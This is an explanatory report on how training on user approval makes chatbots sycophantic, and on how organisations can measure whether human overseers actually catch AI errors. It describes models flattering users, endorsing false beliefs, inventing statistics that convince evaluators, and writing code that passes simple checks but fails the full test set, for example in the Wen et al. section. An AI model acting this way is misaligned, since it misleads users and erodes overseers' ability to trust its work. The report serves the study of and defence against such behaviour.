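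Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when raters tend to prefer sycophantic answers, which agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Suppose a lawyer tells a chatbot that a contract's notice period is 90 days, when it is 30. Before training, the chatbot agrees 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects the lawyer. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, so that answer scores 0.405 higher.

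Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. The strength of training is β, where a higher β means a looser limit. An idealised version of the training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.405β), or 1.5^β. The table also shows the opposite case, in which raters prefer the correction 60 percent of the time.

| Strength of training (β) | Chatbot agrees, if raters lean towards agreement | Chatbot agrees, if raters lean towards correction |
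|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore change the chatbot a lot, for better or worse. But the change is small if the chatbot almost never agreed to begin with. If it had agreed in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a strength of 5 would raise that to fewer than 8.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that endorse a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated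 several new answers to a question and kept only the highest-scoring one, endorsing answers became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

It may also matter who does the rating. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up usually wrote the question too, and may believe any mistake it contains. The lawyer who believes in the 90 days might mark down a correct answer that a separate rater who could check the contract would approve. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training on ratings from the people who asked the questions produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, but they have not tested this.

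### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and then had to withdraw it. The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who told the chatbot that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and got the reply, "That's incredibly powerful." By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the chatbot's standing instructions. It started restoring the previous version on 28 April.

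OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the update's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and others altered how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

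Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

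The company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training and also among its measures in the A/B test. If training makes a chatbot more flattering because users reward flattery, a test that counts users' approval will tend to show an improvement. The company needed a measure that did not depend on users' approval, such as how often the chatbot agreed with statements its testers knew to be false.

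OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as dishonesty or poor reliability, even when A/B tests look good. It did not give up on user feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how it teaches its models to follow its principles, and blamed the update's problems on too much attention to short-term feedback.

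### An experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account cannot isolate the effect of training on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta came closer in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on an answer. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this model's score had relative to scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

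| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still | Lower |

Users put hearts on only about one message in 1,000, so a 28 percent increase would add about 0.3 hearts per 1,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and too much emphasis on hearts could make it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users rarely put hearts on refusals.

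The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on comparisons by expert raters. Its fall shows that users give hearts for different qualities than those expert raters consider helpful, but the experiment did not count factual errors. Han and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The reward model that predicts hearts is therefore good at predicting users' reactions, but that does not mean it can predict whether the answers are right.

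### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both approval and correctness on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average).

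The researchers trained the models with three kinds of reward. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments, and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated how people check code, since evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

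They then asked people to judge answers written before and after the training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. All earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved an answer, how often they approved a wrong one and how often their judgement was mistaken in either direction. For a fair comparison, the rate of approving wrong answers includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

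| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All mistaken judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Reading, evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the middle row, evaluators ended up wrong 59 percent of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

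The evaluators spent at least as long checking answers after training as before, using the full three minutes on reading questions both times and slightly longer on the later programs, but the answers had changed. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and it sometimes invented evidence unrelated to its answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more coherent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

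The trained programming model tended to write code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. The earlier model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 27 percent of the full test set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent.

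Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the problem came from what the researchers had rewarded, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment is early, and its conditions made the evaluators' task hard. The models had about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which was small even in 2024. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words, far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. The evaluators would presumably have caught more errors with unlimited time. Still, someone who clicks a thumbs-up on a contract summary may spend less than three minutes on it, and the contract may be much longer than the experiment's passages.

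*Machine Bullshit* (2025) extends the concern beyond wrong answers that people fail to spot, and argues that rewarding models for approval can make them indifferent to truth. Besides sycophancy, it looks for empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2026 still favoured agreement with a user's mistake on a large minority of questions. Neither study repeats the before-and-after comparison on a leading current model, so the increases in the table may not be the same size in today's chatbots.

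### How people rate an AI that takes their side

People often ask chatbots for advice on their own behaviour, and there is no answer key to check that advice against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. The paper's 2025 preprint lists GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the models, all tested between March and August 2025.

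Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared a flattering AI with one that disapproved of what the user had done. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored with the flattering AI, on seven-point scales except for trust, which was scored from 0 to 7.

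| | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

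In the live chat, participants who used the flattering AI rated its quality about 9 percent higher and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 50 percent of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

In the second experiment, too, participants' trust did not match their reliance. They rated a reply 0.64 points lower in quality, and trusted it less, when they thought an AI had written it. But a flattering reply changed their view of the conflict about as much whether or not they thought an AI had written it.

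These experiments compared an AI that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, and included no neutral AI, so part of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery. In the live chats, the researchers assigned the AI's opinion in advance, whatever the participant had done. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them the flattering AI gave the better answer. The imagined dilemmas partly avoid this problem because forum users had already reached a verdict on them, though those users were not an expert panel.

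Participants also didn't recognise the flattery. The preprint reports that they described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one, so asking users whether a chatbot is unbiased would be a poor way to detect flattery.

### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

Experiments like these last a few minutes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot use outside the laboratory, in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used an AI model to search for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming that strangers are conspiring against the user, declaring the user's partner "toxic", and writing a break-up message that the user sends word for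 word.

Serious cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Milder cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. These figures measure potential rather than actual harm because the researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards.

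Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had occurred. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, but stayed above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. The simple model of noticed and unnoticed errors predicts this difference. People who regret sending a message know something went wrong, while people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory think the chatbot helped them see the truth.

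However, part of that contrast comes from the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Most people never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may have had an unusually good or bad experience. It is also impossible to tell from the data how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People might rate conversations about their relationships highly because those conversations matter to them, though Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern within each subject area.

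The makeup of the feedback can also change over time. Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025. Claude may have become more harmful, or users may have confided in it more. Better models may also have left users with fewer simple failures to complain about, so that potentially harmful conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. A change in the approval rate is equally hard to interpret if the users giving feedback and the conversations they rate keep changing.

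### What preference data can still contribute

Human judgements do contain information about correctness. In the programming experiment, evaluators' verdicts correlated with whether the programs were right at 0.49, not far below the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. In Shapira and colleagues' test, corrections also scored higher than agreement on most of the factual questions. Where corrections score higher, training on preferences should make a chatbot more accurate.

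Negative feedback may be especially useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Similarly, in usability tests, very low ratings were a better sign of failure than very high ratings were of success. Ratings also predict whether people keep using a product, which gives developers a good reason to collect them. Han and colleagues found that the odds of a new user returning in the second week were 8 percent higher for each 10-point rise in the share of heart reactions on the first day, and 7 percent lower for each 10-point rise in the share of thumbs-down.

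Public rankings such as Chatbot Arena combine many people's choices into a score for each model. Companies use these rankings to evaluate and advertise their products, but Wen and colleagues point out that the votes often come from anonymous users who spend as little as a minute on each. Such votes can favor longer answers. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

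Statisticians can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose one model's longer answers beat another's 60 percent of the time, a lead of 0.405 in log-odds. If an analysis of all the votes finds that this much extra length adds 0.3 to a model's lead, the corrected lead is 0.105, and the first model would win only about 53 percent of comparisons between answers of equal length. The same method works for headings, bold type or anything else a computer can count. It can't correct for invented statistics unless someone has first checked the facts.

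Developers can also subtract points from the reward when a chatbot agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement, and cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. But to apply the penalty, developers must reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when a chatbot implies approval without stating it. They must also know which of the users' beliefs are false.

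The large companies combine user approval with other signals. OpenAI lists whether users like an answer alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with its published rules for model behaviour. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central role in training, but that developers now often add examples generated from written principles. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared.

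Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers of the kinds they had found in real conversations. They generated 32 answers to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful as answers picked at random. Users' thumbs-up clicks had suggested a strong preference for such answers. The reward model did not strongly favour them, but it did not reliably steer the chatbot away from them either.

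## How to measure oversight directly

An organisation can test its staff much as the experimenters tested their participants, by giving them work that contains known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

This approach fits how specialists define good oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines effective oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Neither definition includes whether the overseers like the tool. Harms that never happened are hard to count, so most tests count caught errors instead.

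### Planted errors

The legal department with the contract summariser could test its staff like this:

1. Two lawyers compare 100 summaries with the contracts and correct any mistakes.
2. They put a mistake of a kind the tool really makes into 20 of the summaries.
3. The department mixes all 100 into its ordinary work without telling staff which they are.
4. It counts how many of the 20 wrong summaries the staff flag, and how many of the 80 correct ones they flag by mistake.
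5. It withdraws the planted mistakes before anyone acts on them.

If staff flag 12 of the 20, their error-catch rate is 60 percent.

In a guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), similarly suggests that developers give high-risk systems a "forced error" mode, which produces some wrong outputs on purpose. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose to test whether the doctor notices, marks the dose as wrong and enters the right one.

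AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. But staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so the test may overstate how much they catch at work. Whether to plant errors in live use should probably depend on how quickly an output takes effect, since a contract summary can usually wait a day while someone removes the mistake, but an insulin dose can't.

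Sending planted errors through the normal workflow also tests how reviewers work together. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly between them. Each overseer might do well when tested alone but leave the checking to the other at work.

Catching errors only helps if the people who catch them can do something about them. The EDPS gives the example of an algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set school grades in 2020. It gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

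### Telling good reviewers from lenient ones

The error-catch rate is not enough on its own, because someone who flags every summary catches every error. Overall accuracy, the share of all summaries that a reviewer judges correctly, can also mislead. The table shows why by comparing three imaginary employees who each review the same 100 summaries, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Maria | Paul | Lena |
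|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries caught (of 20) | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Correct summaries flagged by mistake (of 80) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.53 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| Response criterion (*c*) | 0.51 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Maria catches three times as many errors as Paul, but her accuracy is only four points higher. Eighty of the 100 summaries are correct, so someone who approved them all unread would match Paul's score of 80 percent. Overall accuracy did not reveal a similar weakness in Shi and colleagues' study of assisted judging.

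The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish what they are looking for from similar things. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as this kind of task. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, had already applied the theory to inaccurate and unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that every summary seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong summaries seem more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. In the simplest version, suspicion follows one bell curve for wrong summaries and another of the same width for correct ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, written *c*, shows how suspicious a summary has to seem before the reviewer flags it.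 It is zero if the reviewer's threshold is halfway between the two centres, and positive if the threshold is higher.

To calculate both, convert each share into a *z* score, its position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50 percent has a *z* score of 0, and smaller shares have negative scores. Maria caught 60 percent of the wrong summaries and flagged 10 percent of the correct ones:

- *d′* = *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.10) = 0.253 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.53
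- *c* = −½ × [*z*(0.60) + *z*(0.10)] = −½ × (0.253 − 1.282) ≈ 0.51

A *d′* of zero would mean that she could not tell wrong summaries from correct ones at all. With a *d′* of 1.53, she would pick out the wrong summary about 86 percent of the time if she saw it side by side with a correct one. Paul would do so about 71 percent of the time.

Lena can tell wrong summaries from correct ones almost as well as Maria, but she flags a summary only when she is quite sure. She catches half as many errors as Maria but has the same accuracy, because she also raises fewer false alarms and both kinds of mistake lower accuracy equally. If a missed error is ten times as bad for the department as a false alarm, Maria's mistakes add up to 88 units (8 × 10 + 8) and Lena's to 142 (14 × 10 + 2).

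The two measures also point to different remedies. Paul may need training or an easier way to compare summaries with contracts. Lena may just need her manager to tell her that false alarms are acceptable. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, which would raise everyone's criterion.

If the catch rate stays low, the department should stop counting its reviewers as a safeguard. The EDPS recommends that, when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

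### Right judgements that turn wrong

A reviewer who misses a planted error might have missed it without the tool too. To isolate the tool's influence, researchers can ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise theirs. Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting "negative consultations", commission errors in which someone gives up a right answer because of wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues adopted this measure.

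Suppose a lawyer answers 100 questions about contracts, then sees an AI's answers, 80 of which are right.

| AI's answer | Lawyer's first answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |
| **All** | **76 right** | **100** | **85** |

The AI raises the lawyer's score from 76 to 85, but there are six negative consultations. As with the pathologists' 7 percent, the rate depends on the denominator. The six are 6 percent of all the questions, 30 percent of those the AI got wrong, and 37.5 percent of the 16 that the AI got wrong and the lawyer had initially got right.

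Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that avoid this problem by using only cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong, here 10 of 16, or 62.5 percent. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second, and always ignoring it gives the reverse. To score 100 percent on both, a person has to choose the right answer every time.

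For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a lawyer first puts a client's liability at €100,000, the AI suggests €200,000 and the lawyer settles on €150,000, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative measure that always lies between 0 and 1 but doesn't reflect the direction of the change. In the same example, a lawyer who raises the estimate to €133,000 and one who cuts it to zero would both score about 0.33, although only the first moved towards the advice. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. In a study of cancer risk that Rosbach and colleagues cite, family doctors gave an AI's advice an average weight of about 0.54. Whether that was too much depends on how accurate the AI was.

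All these measures require people to give an answer before seeing the advice, which they rarely do at work. Writing that answer down may also make them think harder than usual. Using a comparison group that works without advice avoids both problems. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of such comparisons in health care, which found that faulty decision aids made a wrong clinical decision 26 percent more likely.

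### The costs of testing

Small tests give imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. To reliably distinguish a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors from one who catches 50 percent, the department would need to test each of them on nearly 400 planted errors. It would usually do better to pool the results and estimate the whole team's catch rate.

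Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. A lawyer who changes a date by hand might create an obvious contradiction with the next sentence, whereas the tool's own mistakes tend to fit the text around them. The safest errors to plant are ones that the tool has really made and independent reviewers have found, although these leave out any errors the reviewers missed.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if the department reuses them. They may also become more alert if errors are more common than usual, so a test in which one summary in five is wrong could overstate how vigilant they are when one in 50 is wrong. But a test with a realistic error rate is slow. If the department plants one error in every 50 summaries, it needs 5,000 summaries to collect results on 100 errors.

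In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) add that good tests require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat a test after the tool or the staff change.

Simulated reviewers would be cheaper than human ones. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest using AI models that imitate people for early tests of how people and AI systems work together, but caution that current models probably underrepresent human biases and tiredness. Those are among the main reasons people miss errors, so simulated reviewers would be a poor way to measure automation bias.

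Some failures have no known answer to test against. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Unfair treatment may also become visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. An organisation has to look for such patterns in its records, because planting errors in single outputs won't reveal them.

### How to validate a satisfaction score

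Satisfaction surveys are much cheaper than any of these tests, so it would be useful to know whether a survey can ever replace a test. Kulveit and colleagues list the SUS as a measure of people's experience, separate from how well a person and an AI perform together. They argue that before anyone trains a system to score better on an indirect measure, researchers must establish that the measure tracks what they care about.

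To validate a satisfaction score, researchers would need the same people to rate several tools and review outputs from each that are already known to be right or wrong. They could create 30 versions of a contract summariser that differ in how often they are wrong and, separately, in how easy their errors are to spot. If 200 lawyers each tried three versions, every version would have 20 users. The lawyers would flag the summaries they thought were wrong, then fill in the SUS before learning how they had done. The summaries they see from each version should contain errors at that version's usual rate, or the lawyers would be rating a better or worse tool than the one under study.

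The researchers would then analyse the results in two ways:

- **By tool:** Do versions with higher average ratings produce more accurate summaries, and do their users catch a larger share of the errors?
- **By user:** Among people using the same version, do those who give higher ratings have a higher *d′*?

The reliability of a comparison between tools depends mainly on how many tools it includes, even if many people use each one. With only six tools, the correlation between ratings and accuracy would have to be above 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 30, the researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the better-liked of two tools was also the more accurate about two thirds of the time. That might be good enough for choosing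 which tools to test first, but the tools would still need to be tested.

The comparison between users depends more on how many errors each user sees. Suppose lawyers' true catch rates average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each lawyer sees only ten errors, luck accounts for about half of the variation in their results, and a true correlation of 0.4 between catch rates and ratings would appear as 0.28. With 40 errors each, it would appear as 0.36. A small study could therefore miss a real relationship.

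The researchers should also analyse the versions with obvious errors separately from those with subtle ones. If ratings followed accuracy only when errors were obvious, the score would be valid only for tools whose users need it least, because they can easily see the errors themselves.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, but probably not an ordinary contract summariser. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

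The article also names automation bias, requiring companies to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness doesn't always prevent this. The students in Skitka's and Manzey's experiments knew that their aids could fail, and many still followed wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this requirement is difficult to enforce. They also argue that the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias because it focuses on the companies that provide AI systems.

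Article 14 does not specify how to prove that oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to do so. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect the system's errors and correctly overrule it. A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation could tick every item while its staff missed most errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

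These rules do not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new starting dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

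Official guidance on evidence is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain only which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for those systems. A draft European standard on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. This suggests telling staff about the bias may not be enough. The draft was open for public comment until October 2026 and may still change.

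So far, there is no sign that regulators will accept satisfaction surveys as proof of effective oversight. Article 14 does not mention them, and none of the draft standard's clause headings refers to user satisfaction. AESIA's non-binding guide recommends planted errors and training that ends with an assessment, and does not list user surveys as evidence. A questionnaire could still help show that overseers understand a system's limits, but it would have to test their knowledge rather than ask whether they like the system.

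### What satisfaction scores are good for

Satisfaction scores are useful for finding faults that users can see. The intensive care monitor's slightly below-average SUS score could prompt someone to watch the nurses at work and discover that a button was hard to see, though nobody could tell that from the score alone.

Scores can also help predict whether people will keep using a tool, as heart reactions did at Meta. A company deciding how many licences to buy has good reason to ask staff what they think of the tool, even if their answers are weak evidence of its accuracy.

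A third use is to warn that people may avoid a check they find slow or annoying. In METR's second trial, programmers kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. Staff who resent a checking procedure might similarly click through it or skip it when they are busy.

For this reason, a tool for overseeing AI needs to be liked as well as effective. Suppose one checking procedure catches 80 percent of errors when staff follow it, but they find it so tedious that they follow it for only 40 percent of summaries. A quicker procedure catches 50 percent, and staff follow it for 90 percent. If they catch nothing when they skip the check, and skip wrong summaries as often as correct ones:

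- Tedious check: 0.80 × 0.40 = 32 percent of errors caught
- Quick check: 0.50 × 0.90 = 45 percent of errors caught

The quick check is better in practice, although the tedious one would catch more errors in a laboratory test where everyone had to follow it. In daily use, the tedious check would catch more only if staff followed it for at least 57 percent of summaries.

This is a reason to measure how often people follow a check, rather than to choose the check they like best. Managers can make a check compulsory, reserve it for the riskiest contracts or give staff more time for it. Some dislike is also tolerable. Buçinca and colleagues' cognitive forcing designs, for example, reduced overreliance while lowering ratings only slightly. If staff rate a checking procedure poorly, the department should therefore find out whether they are skipping it before deciding to replace it.

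The department would learn more by asking staff about checking the summaries than about the summariser as a whole. It could also ask whether they feel free to overrule the tool. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate for fear of the consequences if the tool turns out to be right. A planted error would show that an employee had let a mistake through, but perhaps only the employee could say that they had noticed it and been afraid to object.
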